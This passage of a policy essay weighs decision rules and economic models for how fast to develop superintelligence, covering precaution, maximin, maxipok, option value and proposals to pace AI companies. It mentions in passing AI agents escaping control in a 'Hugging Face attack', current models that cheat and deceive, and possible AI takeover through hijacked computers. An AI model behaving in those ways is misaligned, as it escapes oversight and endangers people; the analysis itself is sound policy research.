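Jones treats a world without advanced AI as free of extinction risk, so if people stopped developing it, they would lose only the growth it would have brought. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that stopping can be dangerous too. They distinguish "state risk", which comes from living with existing technologies such as nuclear weapons, from "transition risk", which comes from developing new ones. If people stopped all technical progress while the state risk was 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction within a thousand years would be 63%, and extinction would eventually be certain.

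When all the danger is state risk, which builds up with the time spent at a dangerous stage of technology, faster progress makes people safer. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the sum of the hazard rates in all future years. Moving through a dangerous stage twice as fast halves what that stage adds to *X*. In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the hazard at 0.1% a year today and the chance of long-term survival at about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

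Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. Poor societies gain a great deal from new technology and may accept its dangers. Richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on protection. The risk can therefore rise at first and then fall, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve in the economics of pollution. In their main model, the risk falls fast enough to allow long-term survival only if gamma is above 1. The strong risk aversion that makes Jones's society reluctant to gamble on AI therefore also allows growth to lead to safety.

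This argument concerns faster progress in technology as a whole, so it supports speeding up AI less than it may seem to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while other technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. People who want to slow AI similarly fear that its capabilities will outpace safety research.

Much of the danger from AI would also be transition risk. Suppose doubling the speed of development multiplies the annual risk by four, because developers have less time to test each system. Development then takes half as long, but the total risk doubles. If doubling the speed instead doubles the annual risk, as in Jones's model, the total stays the same, and people can reduce it only by stopping earlier. With good safety policy, faster development can lower the total risk even in some cases where it would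 otherwise raise it.

The argument about rising safety spending assumes that governments balance safety against consumption correctly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could overturn their results, and stress that they are not arguing against regulation. In their model, growth helps partly because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, which may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. This is a good argument against halting technology in general, but it does not show whether AI-driven growth of 10% a year would be too fast.

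### Who gets the gains, and who takes the risk?

Jones's calculations use an average American, but people with different incomes should want different policies. One case assumes a gamma of 2, 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction while the AI runs, and no growth after it stops. Someone who consumes half the American average would then want to run the AI for about 11 years, accepting an 11% chance of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average would not want to start it. Jones notes that people in poor countries might reasonably accept gambles that rich people would refuse.

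That conclusion depends on AI raising everyone's consumption by the same percentage. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poorer people could face the same risk of death for little benefit. In the example, the person on half the average would need their own consumption to grow by more than 2.5% a year for the risk to be worthwhile, which an average growth rate of 10% does not guarantee.

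The models also assume that one planner decides for everybody. In reality, if a country refused to run a dangerous AI, its people could still die in a catastrophe caused by a rival's AI, and they would miss the growth as well. For that country, δ in Jones's rule should be only the extra risk that its own use of AI creates. That extra risk could be small if the rival would go ahead regardless, or large if joining in made both sides rush development.

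Companies face a similar conflict of interest. A company that builds a dangerous AI collects much of the profit, while the risk of extinction falls on everyone. Jones concludes that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, meaning a different policy could make some people better off and nobody worse off. He asks whether governments should tax the chips that AI companies use and spend the money on safety research.

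## Which decision rule should apply when the odds are unknown?

The calculations of Bostrom and Jones depend on an estimate of the risk of extinction, and published estimates run from well under 1% to more than 99%. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) suggests that AI may be a case of uncertainty. He doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10% or 60%.

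Some economists deny that such uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability, because their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. He concedes that complete uncertainty is rare. More often people know that a probability lies within some range, which he calls bounded uncertainty.

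An invented example shows how heavily a choice can depend on the decision rule. A government can launch superintelligence now with a 20% risk of extinction, launch it in ten years with a 10% risk, or never launch it. As in Bostrom's model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch, and 2.5% of people die each year before launch. The table gives the average years of life left to a person alive today in each of three possible futures.

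| Option | Safe now and later (80%) | Safe only after ten more years of work (10%) | Deadly either way (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 1,120 |
| Launch in ten years | 1,099 | 1,099 | 9 | 990 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A successful launch in ten years gives less than 1,400 years because about 22% of people would die before it.

### Expected value

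For people alive today, launching now has the higher expected value, but this result depends on the assumed death rate of 2.5% a year. At the world's current rate of about 0.8%, waiting would give an expected 1,173 years and come out ahead. The two options tie at about 1.3%. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should prefer the ten-year wait at any of these death rates, because it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%.

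Now suppose that nobody knows the 20% and 10% figures. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when the uncertainty has bounds. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it wherever in that range the benefits fall. In the example, if ten years of work would halve the risk, whatever its size, launching now gives the living more years than waiting only if today's risk is below 35%. A government sure that the risk was between 1% and 20% could therefore decide without knowing more, but a range of 5% to 60% would be too wide because it includes values on both sides of 35%.

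Another approach is to treat every possibility as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. If each of the three cases in the table has a one-in-three chance, waiting gives 736 years and launching now gives 467. But someone might list only two cases, in which superintelligence is either safe or deadly whenever it arrives. With even odds, launching now gives 700 years and waiting gives 554. The better choice depends on how the cases are listed, even though nobody has learned anything about AI. This supports Sunstein's view that the principle is "essentially arbitrary".

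### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The best-known versions come from environmental law. Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from the 1992 United Nations conference, bars governments from postponing cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is unsettled.

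The Rio version is weak and hard to disagree with. It is enough to reject the argument that governments should leave AI alone until somebody proves it dangerous. But it doesn't determine which of the three options in the example to choose, and its condition that measures be "cost-effective" still requires weighing gains against losses.

Six years later, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and wrote a stronger one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, the Wingspread statement calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strictest versions prohibit an activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk, which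 would rule out launching superintelligence whether the risk was 20% or 10%.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. Never launching superintelligence would leave people to die of diseases it might have cured. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

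This objection works well against a rule that forbids all serious harm, but much less well against one that covers only extinction, because deaths from ageing do not end humanity. A rule against extinction could forbid a dangerous launch and still allow people to wait. It would forbid both only if waiting also endangered humanity, perhaps through a pandemic that superintelligence would have stopped. People would then have to compare the two dangers, and a precautionary rule gives them no way to do that.

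Sunstein does not object to weak precaution and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. For AI, this favours starting with the milder responses. The Hugging Face attack is direct evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, which supports rules on containment and reporting. The evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone is much less direct.

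### Choosing the best worst case

A government that wants a rule requiring no probabilities could use maximin, which selects the option with the best worst case. In the table, the worst outcome is immediate death for a launch now, about nine years of life for a launch in ten years, and 40 years of life for never launching. Maximin therefore favours never launching. The usual objection is that it would do so even if the risk of extinction were one in a trillion.

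The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable in some circumstances. He imagined a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take B. Adapting conditions that the political philosopher John Rawls had set out, Gardiner defended maximin when four things are true:

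1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Superintelligence nearly meets three of these conditions. Estimates of the risk differ enormously, nearly everyone finds extinction unacceptable, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 considered catastrophe a realistic possibility.

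People will disagree about the second condition. Someone who expects a full and healthy life may care little about living for centuries, but a patient with a year to live has no decent minimum to protect and may care a great deal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred interpreted this condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. If extinction is such an outcome, maximin can apply even to people who badly want the cures. But Bostrom and his critics disagree about whether any gain could outweigh a risk of extinction, so this interpretation won't persuade anyone who accepts Bostrom's calculation.

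Sunstein's later defence of maximin is more qualified than Gardiner's. He thinks regulators can often judge how bad the worst case is, and how much they would give up by avoiding it, even when they can't put odds on either. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin requires a ban, but Sunstein would probably permit the technology, because the possible loss is small and the possible gain is large. With AI, the possible loss and the possible gain are both enormous, and he warns that removing the worst cases would also remove "extraordinary gains", and that the best cases may amount to miracles.

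He nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He can accept people taking too many precautions as a result. His argument supports expensive safeguards and perhaps a long delay, but it does not clearly support giving up superintelligence forever, because he recommends maximin most firmly where it does not cause extremely large losses.

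Past uses of maximin are also a reason for caution. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met his conditions for using the rule, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein now finds both examples "badly out of date". A society that used maximin against every uncertain catastrophe might also spend all its resources on the first few and have nothing left for dangers it knew to be likely.

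*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for stressing the worst case. People who can't put precise odds on the outcomes may decide to reason as if the odds were unfavourable, and people who know the odds may still choose to give bad outcomes extra weight. Better research on AI risk would weaken the first reason for caution but not the second.

Maximin also stops being useful if humanity could go extinct without superintelligence. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could kill everyone next year whether or not anyone launches an AI, so all three options have nearly the same worst case.

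Minimax regret avoids some of these problems. An option's regret in a given case is the difference between its result and the best result available in that case. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. It uses no probabilities, but it counts missed benefits.

| Option | Regret if safe now and later | Regret if safe only after ten years | Regret if deadly either way | Largest regret |
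|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 1,099 | 40 | 1,099 |
| Launch in ten years | 301 | 0 | 31 | 301 |
| Never launch | 1,360 | 1,059 | 0 | 1,360 |

Minimax regret favours the ten-year wait by a wide margin. But the table leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI more dangerous, for instance because a less careful country builds it first. Adding a case in which superintelligence is safe now and deadly in ten years raises the largest regret of waiting to 1,391 years, and launching now becomes the best choice. Like the principle of insufficient reason, minimax regret depends on which cases people include.

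### Maximising the chance of an acceptable future

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* explains that he meant it for people acting out of impersonal concern, and that an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule follows the reasoning of his *Astronomical Waste*, in which a small cut in existential risk outweighs an enormous delay.

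In the example, maxipok ranks launching in ten years above launching now, because the chance of an OK outcome is 90% rather than 80%. Its ranking of never launching depends on the definition of existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. If a world that never builds superintelligence has lost most of its potential, never launching guarantees failure and is the worst of the three options. If that world counts as OK, never launching is the best option, provided that other dangers don't destroy humanity's potential anyway.

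Maxipok requires probabilities for fewer outcomes, but it still requires them, so it does not solve the problem of unknown odds. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a critical essay published in January 2026, considered this the rule's main defect. Slowing AI development might reduce the risk, but so might developing advanced AI before someone less scrupulous does, and telling people to minimise the risk doesn't help them if they can't tell which approach would do so.

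MacAskill and Assadi make a different objection in *Against Maxipok*. They argue that the rule treats nearly every outcome as either close to the best possible or close to worthless. They imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian rule and make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, creating that government would be the right choice, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% of its potential to 95%.

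The same calculation applies to a halt. In the example, waiting ten years raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. If the powers needed to enforce the wait made the future more than about 11% worse, the loss would outweigh the gain. MacAskill and Assadi think such lasting damage is reasonably likely in the coming century, because advanced AI could enforce a constitution or keep a dictator in power indefinitely. The danger exists with or without a halt, since a company or government that launched superintelligence first could use it in the same way.

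### Can a tiny chance of utopia settle the matter?

Expected value has a well-known weakness when outcomes are vast. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) illustrates it with a donor who has $2,000. One charity would certainly save a person from malaria. The other does speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. The physics has the higher expected value, however small the chance. "Fanaticism" is the view that for any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better than a modest sure gain.

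Critics often raise this problem against people who fear extinction, because those people multiply small risks by trillions of future lives. It applies equally to promises of utopia. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that almost certainly kills whoever drinks it but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving them a trillion years of happy life. That chance is worth 1,000 years in expectation, far more than the 40 years the average person has left.

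Suppose someone claims that an immediate launch has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving everyone a trillion years, and that waiting would forfeit it. The claim adds 1,000 years to the expected value of launching now. Launching now would then be better than waiting ten years, by 1,014 years to 990, even if an immediate launch had a 99% chance of killing everyone. A critic could reply that the launch also has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a trillion years of misery, which would exactly cancel the claimed benefit. Nobody has evidence for either figure, so the decision would depend on which unsupported figure was larger.

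Jones's growth model gives a result of this kind when gamma is 1 or less and well-being has no upper limit.

One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But if the threshold were one in a million, a thousand separate projects could each carry a risk just below it, and the rule would ignore every one of them even though their combined risk was nearly one in a thousand. Another solution is to cap the value of an outcome, as Jones's model does when gamma is above 1. Wilkinson argues that this has strange consequences. If total value is capped, each extra good life adds less when there have already been many, so the right choice today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

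He also offers a step-by-step argument for accepting fanaticism. Most people would trade a sure gain for one that is slightly less likely but vastly larger. If each trade cuts the probability of winning by 1%, the chance after 2,000 trades is about two in a billion. Anyone who rejects that final gamble has to refuse one of the trades, though each looks attractive.

Wilkinson shows that every alternative to fanaticism has drawbacks, but a government could reasonably accept them. A probability threshold or a ceiling on value may give odd answers in cases about ancient Egypt and still protect the public from anyone who makes a large enough promise. The problem also has limited relevance to the main dispute over AI, because neither a 5% or 10% risk of catastrophe nor the chance that superintelligence would cure major diseases is tiny. An argument can fairly be called fanatical when it works only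 because the stakes are astronomical. Examples are the claim that a fifty-year halt is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one part in twenty million, and the claim that a remote hope of near-immortality justifies almost any danger.

### The proactionary principle

Some opponents of precaution have proposed their own rule. After a 2004 summit of technology enthusiasts, the philosopher Max More argued in *The Proactionary Principle* that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that people who want to restrict it should bear the burden of proof. In his view, they should count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, rely on science instead of popular fear, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. He thinks that if earlier generations had followed the precautionary principle, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

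His principle allows restrictions if an activity's potential harm is both severe and reasonably probable, and it gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones. A 20% risk of extinction would meet both conditions. The principle also favours the measure with the highest expected value, so when the odds are known it gives much the same answers as an ordinary expected-value calculation. When the odds are unknown, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, which falls on a launch's opponents. The launch may go ahead unless they can show that the danger is significant.

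The futurist David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objects that innovators can learn from their mistakes only if the mistakes are local. He would let people learn from errors that cause "harm", but he wants a different approach to errors that could cause "ruin" for everyone. In reply, More said he had never advocated speed without safety measures. He wants to hold the makers and users of AI accountable through existing liability law, product recalls and insurance, and he distrusts a central AI agency because regulators have their own incentives and industries tend to capture them.

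More's worry about agencies is reasonable, but his alternative, liability, fails for extinction, which is the case that matters most here. Liability deters a company because victims can sue it afterwards. After extinction there would be no victims, courts or insurers, so a company would have no financial reason to take the last few percentage points of that risk seriously.

Wood and More also disagreed about how to estimate whether a danger is significant. More had quoted a list of eight conditions, such as the AI being deceptive and uncontrollable, that would all have to hold for AI to destroy humanity. If each condition has an even chance of holding, independently of the others, the probability of all eight is 0.4%. Wood answered that AI could lead to catastrophe in several ways, so their probabilities add up. Four unrelated routes at 0.4% each make about 1.6%. More accepted that adding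 makes sense for the full range of AI dangers, but he defended his list for the specific scenario he had been discussing.

More has since argued mainly that delay is dangerous. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports a debate with Yudkowsky in which More stressed that everyone now alive is dying of old age and that advanced AI could help. Bostrom makes the same argument with numbers. More's version shows that restraint also harms people, but not that it harms more people than a launch would put at risk.

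### Limits on risk in other industries

Industries that can kill many people at once usually work to a fixed limit on risk. Aviation regulators in America and Europe require any type of failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of around one in a billion or less per hour of flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for severe damage to the core. Sunstein cites a similar threshold in food safety, where American regulators interpreted a law against cancer-causing additives as allowing a risk of up to one in a million.

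The table shows how long people in the example would have to wait for the 20% risk of a launch to fall to each of these levels.

| Highest acceptable risk | Wait if the risk halves every ten years | Wait if it halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (reactor core damage) | 110 years | 11 years |
| 1 in a million (food additives) | 176 years | 18 years |
| 1 in a billion (aircraft failure) | 276 years | 28 years |

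At the slower rate, virtually nobody alive today would live to see superintelligence even under the nuclear benchmark, but most people would at the faster rate. A fixed limit is therefore little help in deciding how long to wait unless people know how quickly safety research is working.

The figures are not strictly comparable. The aviation limit applies to each hour of flight and the nuclear one to each year of operation, whereas a launch might happen only once. Damage to a reactor core can occur without killing anyone, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, and a plane crash kills hundreds of people at most. Extinction would kill eight billion people and leave no one to investigate. That is a reason for a stricter limit, though superintelligence might also save far more lives than air travel does, which favors a looser one.

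Britain's Health and Safety Executive has a more flexible system, which it first developed for nuclear power stations. It treats a one-in-10,000 annual chance of death as the most that industry should normally impose on a member of the public, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A similar rule for AI would set a limit on risk that no promised benefit could override, with costs weighed only below that limit.

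Aircraft makers and reactor operators can show that they meet such limits because they can test each part separately and learn from decades of records. No developer can show that the risk from a superintelligence is one in 10,000 rather than one in 100. In practice, a strict numerical limit would forbid a launch until somebody invented a way to measure that risk.

### Consent and the burden of proof

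Air passengers choose to fly, and people who live near a reactor can vote for the government that regulates it and may be able to move away. Launching an AI system that risked extinction would endanger everyone, including children and citizens of countries with no say in the decision. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) observe in *Knowing and acting* that how much knowledge people demand before acting tends to depend on their situation. In their example of fossil fuel production, companies gain from going ahead early and do not bear all the harm from the pollution. Similarly, AI developers would collect much of the profit from a risk that falls on everyone.

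Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban on launching. It would also block a delay, because some people who would die during the wait would surely vote to launch. Requiring everyone to agree to every serious risk is as paralysing as strong precaution.

The two impositions still differ, because a failed launch would kill people who could otherwise have gone on living, while a delay withholds a treatment that does not yet exist. Law and common morality generally judge killing more harshly than failing to rescue, which is a good reason to demand broader consent for a launch than for a delay. But this doesn't justify every delay, however long, since a person who dies in the twentieth year of a pointless halt has a legitimate complaint.

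A decision that binds everyone can at least follow a fair procedure. The Wingspread statement calls for one that is open, informed and democratic, includes the people who may be affected, and examines every alternative, including no action. Haggstrom's proposal to require the consent of a majority of people worldwide would be a demanding version. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, look instead for policies that people with very different values would all have reason to support. For example, they want the benefits to arrive soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of them, but they also want careful development because the risk of destruction may not be small. Many people could accept both aims, but the two conflict, and somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

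When the odds are unknown, the burden of proof can by itself determine whether a launch goes ahead. Nobody can currently prove that a superintelligence would be safe or that it would be deadly, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose. The Wingspread statement puts the burden on developers, while More puts it on regulators.

Developers have better access to evidence. Sunstein cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who for this reason supports shifting the burden of proof to an activity's proponents, though he recognises that this can lead to too much regulation. Sunstein adds that everything depends on what the proponents have to show. Requiring developers to prove that an untested superintelligence is certain to be safe would amount to a permanent ban. They could in principle meet a demanding standard that required independent evidence that their systems stay contained and that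 monitors detect deception when testers deliberately provoke it.

Wood's distinction between harm and ruin suggests how to divide the burden of proof. If a mistake would be limited and reversible, as with most uses of existing AI, it makes sense for regulators to have to justify their restrictions. A company that wants to launch something that could kill everyone should have to justify the launch first. A permanent ban would also be very hard to reverse and could deprive billions of people of cures, so its supporters should have to provide much stronger evidence than people who ask for a pause with a workable way to end it.

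## When is waiting worth its cost?

A government that does not know how dangerous superintelligence would be may be able to find out by waiting. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, proved that a planner who expects better information should be less willing to take an irreversible step than a comparison of today's expected values suggests. For example, engineers who delay flooding a valley for a dam can still flood it next year, but they cannot restore the valley once they have flooded it.

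The invented launch has a 5% chance of catastrophe, an expected gain of 95 units and an expected loss of 50, so its expected value is 45. If a year of study would show for certain whether the system was deadly, the government could wait and launch only a safe one, which would raise the expected value to 95. The option value of waiting is the difference, 50 units, so waiting is worthwhile if the losses from the delay are smaller than that. The option value would fall to 25 if the study detected only half of all deadly systems, and to zero if the results could not change the government's decision.

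The dam example assumes that delay does no permanent harm. Delaying AI might, because anyone who dies during the wait can never receive a cure that arrives later. Launching and waiting both close off options for good, so the 1974 result cannot show which is better. That depends on the size of each loss. A launch that went wrong could kill everyone, while a year's delay deprives about 0.8% of people of whatever a safe superintelligence would have given them.

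Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses rough figures to compare the risks of delay with the safety it could gain. He puts each person's chance of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. He calculates that even if a safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

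The same figures limit how long a wait can be justified. If the total risk from AI is 1%, a delay can remove at most one percentage point. Removing all of it would justify waiting about 16 months to protect people now alive, or ten years to protect humanity's future. Carlsmith criticises people who would favour restraint even at a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly the risk is falling.

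### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Waiting has option value only if new information arrives in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Using it only a little at first limits the damage if it turns out to be harmful, and people can use it more as they become more confident that it is safe.

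In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) contrasts this result with one by Joshua Gans (2025), who studied learning that comes from adoption. That kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, since a society that adopts AI more slowly learns less.

AI involves both kinds of learning. OpenAI discovered what its agents would do to Hugging Face only because it was running them, but the investigators then needed time to work out why. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. A company decides how far to scale it up in each period and can never scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator. It also has a stronger incentive to expand than society does, either because it does not bear all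 the harm or because it would capture an outsized share of the gains.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may grow in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control, using only what it knows, and forbids the company to go faster. The company may still go slower. A company eager to expand will hold back only if it has bad news or expects to learn something worth waiting for, and in either case society benefits from its caution. Society therefore does at least as well as under the regulator's own plan, whatever the company knows or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees a better worst-case result. They also show that, among policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit gives the regulator no reason to replace it later.

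This guarantee protects a regulator who does not know what the company knows, but to calculate the cap, the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is bad. The model also has only one company, so nobody else can overtake it while it waits.

Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a slower pace can allow time to make a technology safer through research or new laws and institutions. In an extension of the model, a bad technology can become good over time, but more slowly the further the company has scaled it up. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy in this extension.

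### What would people do with the time?

In September 2026, Amodei argued that pausing AI in 2023 made little sense because developers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their dangers, he wrote, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can study why and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to get better at making AI pursue the goals people intend (alignment).

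Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The second is his fear that, within six to twelve months, agents that behave as badly as those in the Hugging Face attack but are more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wants independent evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at global coordination. His November essay added proposals for legislation.

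Researchers can plausibly learn more from today's models than they could have from those of 2023, though nobody has measured how much more. But they will presumably learn even more from next year's models, so the argument does not show when to slow down. Bostrom extends the same reasoning to argue for a short pause just before deployment. Amodei may also undervalue what people could have done with extra time in 2023. Better alarms would have helped OpenAI notice the Hugging Face attack sooner, and a company can practise raising alarms without a powerful model.

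Others think a year or two is far too little. Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI speeding up safety research. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate a longer slowdown.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 km/h is not enough and the driver has to stop. The analogy works if the fog never lifts, because a slower car then just reaches the edge later, but slowing down makes sense if the driver can use the extra time to find out where the edge is.

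Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", which means developing the ability to slow AI down before anyone knows whether it will be needed. This keeps the option open with little downside, since a government that can stop AI can still choose not to. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are too few and too slow, but those systems would also need time to do it.

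He also doubts that one long pause would solve the problem permanently. He prefers safety checks at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to pass them. A total shutdown would block the research on real AI systems that it was supposed to make time for.

### Four ways to slow the leading companies

In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, describes four options for what a government could require, with example figures.

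| Option | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their most capable models, for instance by using all their computing power to serve customers |
| Minimum shares | Use at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish |
| Older models for research | Do AI research only with AI models that finished training at least nine months ago |
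| Risk cap | Keep their existential risk below 1% a month, as estimated by independent assessors |

Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with the simplest option and moving towards the risk cap, which they consider best if governments can run it well. They would use either minimum shares or the rule on older models, but not both.

The publication rule in the second option helps auditors, who may struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable but can easily check whether a company has published it. A company would also have little reason to disguise capability research as safety work, because it would pay for all the computing power and have to share the results with its competitors.

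The rule on older models would slow progress most if AI were improving itself quickly. Someone who doubts this will happen could accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little. The rule's disadvantage is that auditors would have to recognise when a company was using AI to do AI research.

A risk cap rewards safety directly. A company could meet it by choosing a safer but less efficient design or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved, and could move quickly when it had good evidence of safety. But the cap depends on assessors' judgment, so companies could pressure the assessors, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Lifland and colleagues admit that a 1% monthly risk is enormous compared with the limits in aviation, but they think even that might be very hard to achieve.

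In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that an intelligence explosion would come about a year later if, from January 2027, companies could use no more than 15% of their computing power to improve capabilities. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

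Factories would keep making AI chips during a pause in AI development, and companies could use all their new chips for training as soon as it ended. A company whose computing power doubles every six months would have four times as much after a year. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If both trends continued through a year-long pause, the company would have the equivalent of about eleven times its original computing power, although Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause.

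Lifland and colleagues call unused computing power "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff if an international agreement broke down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. He prefers to adjust the pace, which he compares to flattening the curve of an epidemic.

This is a serious objection to a pause that simply expires. It is weaker against a rule that still limits capability research afterwards, because the extra chips could then go to customers or safety work. Keeping chips busy during the pause would not be enough by itself, since a company could quickly switch them from serving customers to training.

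### Can a cap on risk and a cap on delay both hold?

A government might want to promise that monthly risk will stay low and that AI will not arrive too late. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. He models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work.

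A company divides its computing power *K*, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. Let *F* be the capability of its best model, rising from 0 to 1 over the period, and *x* the share of computing power for capability research. Capability grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*).

Quadrupling the computing power for research therefore doubles the speed of the research. The term φ(*F*) represents AI's help with the research. With the same computing power, this help makes research ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

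Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*. With *s* as its share of computing power, *S* grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *a* × 0.086 × *y*(*s*).

Here *a* is the unknown productivity of safety research, and *y*(*s*) is the speed of learning when safety gets a share *s* of computing power, relative to the speed at the usual 5%. Gan assumes that half of learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest grows with the square root of the safety share. Putting all computing power into safety, twenty times the usual share, therefore makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

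The hazard rate for a catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of control over AI, is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, *h* is the state risk of operating a model of a given capability, and *k* is the transition risk of advancing to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. When *a* is 1, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

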